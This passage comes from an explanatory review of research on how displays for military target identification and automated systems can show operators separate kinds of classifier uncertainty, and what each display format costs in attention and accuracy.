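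Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use such an aid better when they know how reliable it is. In a simulated combat task, 24 people decided whether to shoot, with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others, who had to work out the reliability from experience.

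Neyedli and colleagues (2011) displayed the reliability of a target-identification aid. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately. They also told friend from enemy better when the information appeared as a random mesh of coloured cells than when it appeared as a pie chart. This counts against showing two separate readings, at least to someone who has to decide within seconds whether to shoot.

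In these tasks, "unknown" mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, although the word suggests epistemic uncertainty. The device cannot learn more from a missing reply, and the share of friends among silent targets is a stable rate that the researchers could tell people. The results therefore support displaying a tested error rate for distant smudges, but they are little help with the new camouflage, for which nobody has a rate.

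Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, proposes a fuller report for targets beyond the horizon. Farrell, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, wants the operator to know about four problems:

- The evidence about an object may be imprecise.
- It may be unclear which object the evidence belongs to.
- Different sensors may contradict each other.
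- The right answer may be missing from the list.

Farrell's method handles the last problem by leaving some belief unassigned. Suppose a camera gives 99% to "tank" and 1% to "truck", while a radar gives 99% to "bus" and 1% to "truck". The usual rule multiplies the two sensors' figures and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Only "truck" has support from both sensors, so it ends up with 100%, although each sensor gave it only 1%. Farrell's method doesn't rescale, so "truck" gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 goes to "none of these".

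The warning can still disappear before it reaches the operator. To support a decision, the method converts beliefs into probabilities by dividing them by the share of belief not assigned to "none of these". Here that gives 0.0001 / 0.0001, so "truck" is back at 100%. The display must therefore show the 0.9999 beside the probability. Even then, the operator can't tell from that figure whether the vehicle is of an unlisted type or one of the sensors is faulty.

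A display that shows only aleatoric and epistemic estimates leaves out uncertainty about which object the evidence belongs to. In Farrell's example, the tracks of an enemy and a civilian cross, and afterwards the system can't tell which is which. Even a perfect classifier with a clear picture from before the crossing would not help. An operator who sees low aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty about the picture could still attack the wrong target.

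### Two bars, verbal levels or a stated cause

Perhaps the most obvious design is two bars, one for each kind of uncertainty. In the closest test, Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed some drivers of a simulated automated car a row of seven bars for overall uncertainty. These drivers took over faster when necessary than drivers who didn't see the bars, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. A second set of bars would encourage operators to compare heights. If the estimates came from a small ensemble, this comparison would mislead them, because the aleatoric bar would nearly always be taller for confident detections.

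Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, draw three sources of uncertainty in one plot. The background colour shows how common an input is in the training data, separate lines show how much the models disagree, and shading shows the spread of likely answers. In their example, the models agree in a region with few training points, so the plot shows a gap in the data that disagreement alone would not reveal. This could help an engineer studying a model with one input and one output, but a camera image has far too many inputs to plot this way.

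The second house-price experiment used verbal levels, which are easier to read at a glance. Holstein and colleagues chose them to reduce mental effort and to help people who are uncomfortable with numbers, but they acknowledge that people interpret such words differently. They also set each level relative only to other cases of the same kind of uncertainty. A "very high" epistemic level could therefore correspond to a smaller error than a "low" aleatoric one, which would mislead anyone who compared the two levels directly.

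In a US Army report on displays for autonomous systems, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) point out that people underestimate changes near the ends of the probability scale. An increase from 95% to 99% looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Several studies they review found that people decided no better with numerical probabilities than with words such as "likely", and sometimes worse.

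In an experiment by Finger and Bisantz, people had to decide whether an icon stood for a hostile or a friendly object. They did better when the icon only became less distinct as uncertainty rose than when the display also gave a probability. A blurred icon would be a natural symbol for frame A, but for frame B it would suggest the wrong remedy, because the operator would assume that the picture was blurred.

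Stating the cause of the uncertainty avoids this confusion, and some military evidence supports this. Cha and colleagues report two experiments with IMPACT, a planning system that controls unmanned vehicles guarding a military base. The software recommended one of two plans, but in three out of eight trials new information made the other plan better, and the operator had to notice. In the first experiment, the display made uncertain items translucent, which had little effect on performance. In the second, it also explained the uncertainty in yellow text, for example by saying that the condition of a particular road was unknown, and performance improved.

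The evidence is only suggestive. The designers had also rearranged the whole display between the two experiments, and Cha and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the improvement. The participants were university volunteers rather than soldiers, and the experiments did not compare epistemic causes with aleatoric ones. Other work suggests a similar effect. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 system by Schaekermann and colleagues that marked cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for each answer. Experts then reviewed more of the contentious cases. How accurately they corrected the system's labels depended on how relevant the arguments were, so a warning can fail to help if its explanation is poor.

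| Format | What the operator might see | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars | A short bar for the picture and a tall one for unfamiliarity | Drivers benefited from bars for one overall uncertainty | The heights may not be comparable |
| Verbal levels | "Picture: clear. Unfamiliarity: very high" | Average reliance on house-price advice did not change | Words and levels mean different things to different people |
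| Stated cause | "Unlike any vehicle in the training images" | Planning improved, but the display had also changed | It sounds definite even when the split is wrong |

No experiment described here compares these three formats directly. Marusich and colleagues tested four ways of showing a single uncertainty figure with 600 people, using either a needle or a set of dots to show either one probability or a range of them. The format did not affect accuracy. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were inconsistent with every format, though slightly more sensitive to words than to graphics. The choice of graphic may therefore matter less than whether the operator can act on what the display shows.

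Holstein and colleagues suggest a layered display that shows the overall uncertainty first and its sources on request. This would keep the screen simple, but an operator has to suspect a problem before asking for details, and a display that labels a striped armoured vehicle "99% truck" would give no reason to ask.

### The price of another thing to watch

Each reading added to a display takes attention from something else. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured this in 2019 in *Automation Transparency*, with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes in intermittent fog while the driver solved visual search puzzles on a tablet. One group also had an uncertainty display, a beating heart whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, the car signalled the driver to take control, 7 seconds before it would have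 hit a stopped vehicle.

Drivers with the display took over more safely. At the closest point they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They were not significantly faster to touch the controls, so the benefit probably came from having already looked at the road. They also correctly answered more questions about the traffic around them.

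But they solved fewer puzzles than the other group, even in clear weather when the display gave no cause for concern, because they kept checking it. In the period before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the display. They also reported more effort, the only item on the workload questionnaire that differed significantly between the groups, and said in interviews that they particularly disliked having to watch for changes.

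For an operator who supervises several drones, the other drones take the place of the puzzles. A second uncertainty reading would probably require even more glances, though Kunze and colleagues tested only one. They recommend less obtrusive displays that people can notice without looking straight at them. A drone could also give no alert until one of its estimates crosses a threshold, and then report the cause. This saves attention while the system is working well, but too many false alarms would lead the operator to ignore the alerts.

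Aleatoric uncertainty may need a message too, even when people can see its cause. Drivers without the display could see the fog through the windscreen, yet their trust in the car did not change with the visibility. It seems they either didn't connect poor visibility with a less reliable car or were too busy with the puzzles to think about it. An operator who can see that a picture is blurred may likewise not realize that the classifier's output is unreliable.

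### Displays in service and military rules

No fielded military system or published military rule appears to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. IMPACT was a research prototype, Farrell describes a method, and the combat identification experiments took place in simulators. Such displays could exist unreported, since armed forces publish little about the screens their operators use.

Cha and colleagues cite US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, for the principle that human supervisors must understand the risks and limitations of the systems they are responsible for. The directive doesn't require displays to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. A single confidence score could satisfy it if the operator's training explained what the score leaves out.

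The nearest thing to a rule about separating the two kinds of uncertainty is Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysts. It requires analysts not to put the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, so that readers don't mix them up. An analyst who writes that an attack is "likely" must say separately how solid the basis for that judgement is. The directive covers written reports rather than drone displays, and its distinction is not quite the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But commanders who read such reports are already used to the idea that a 50% likelihood can rest on a lot of evidence or on almost none.
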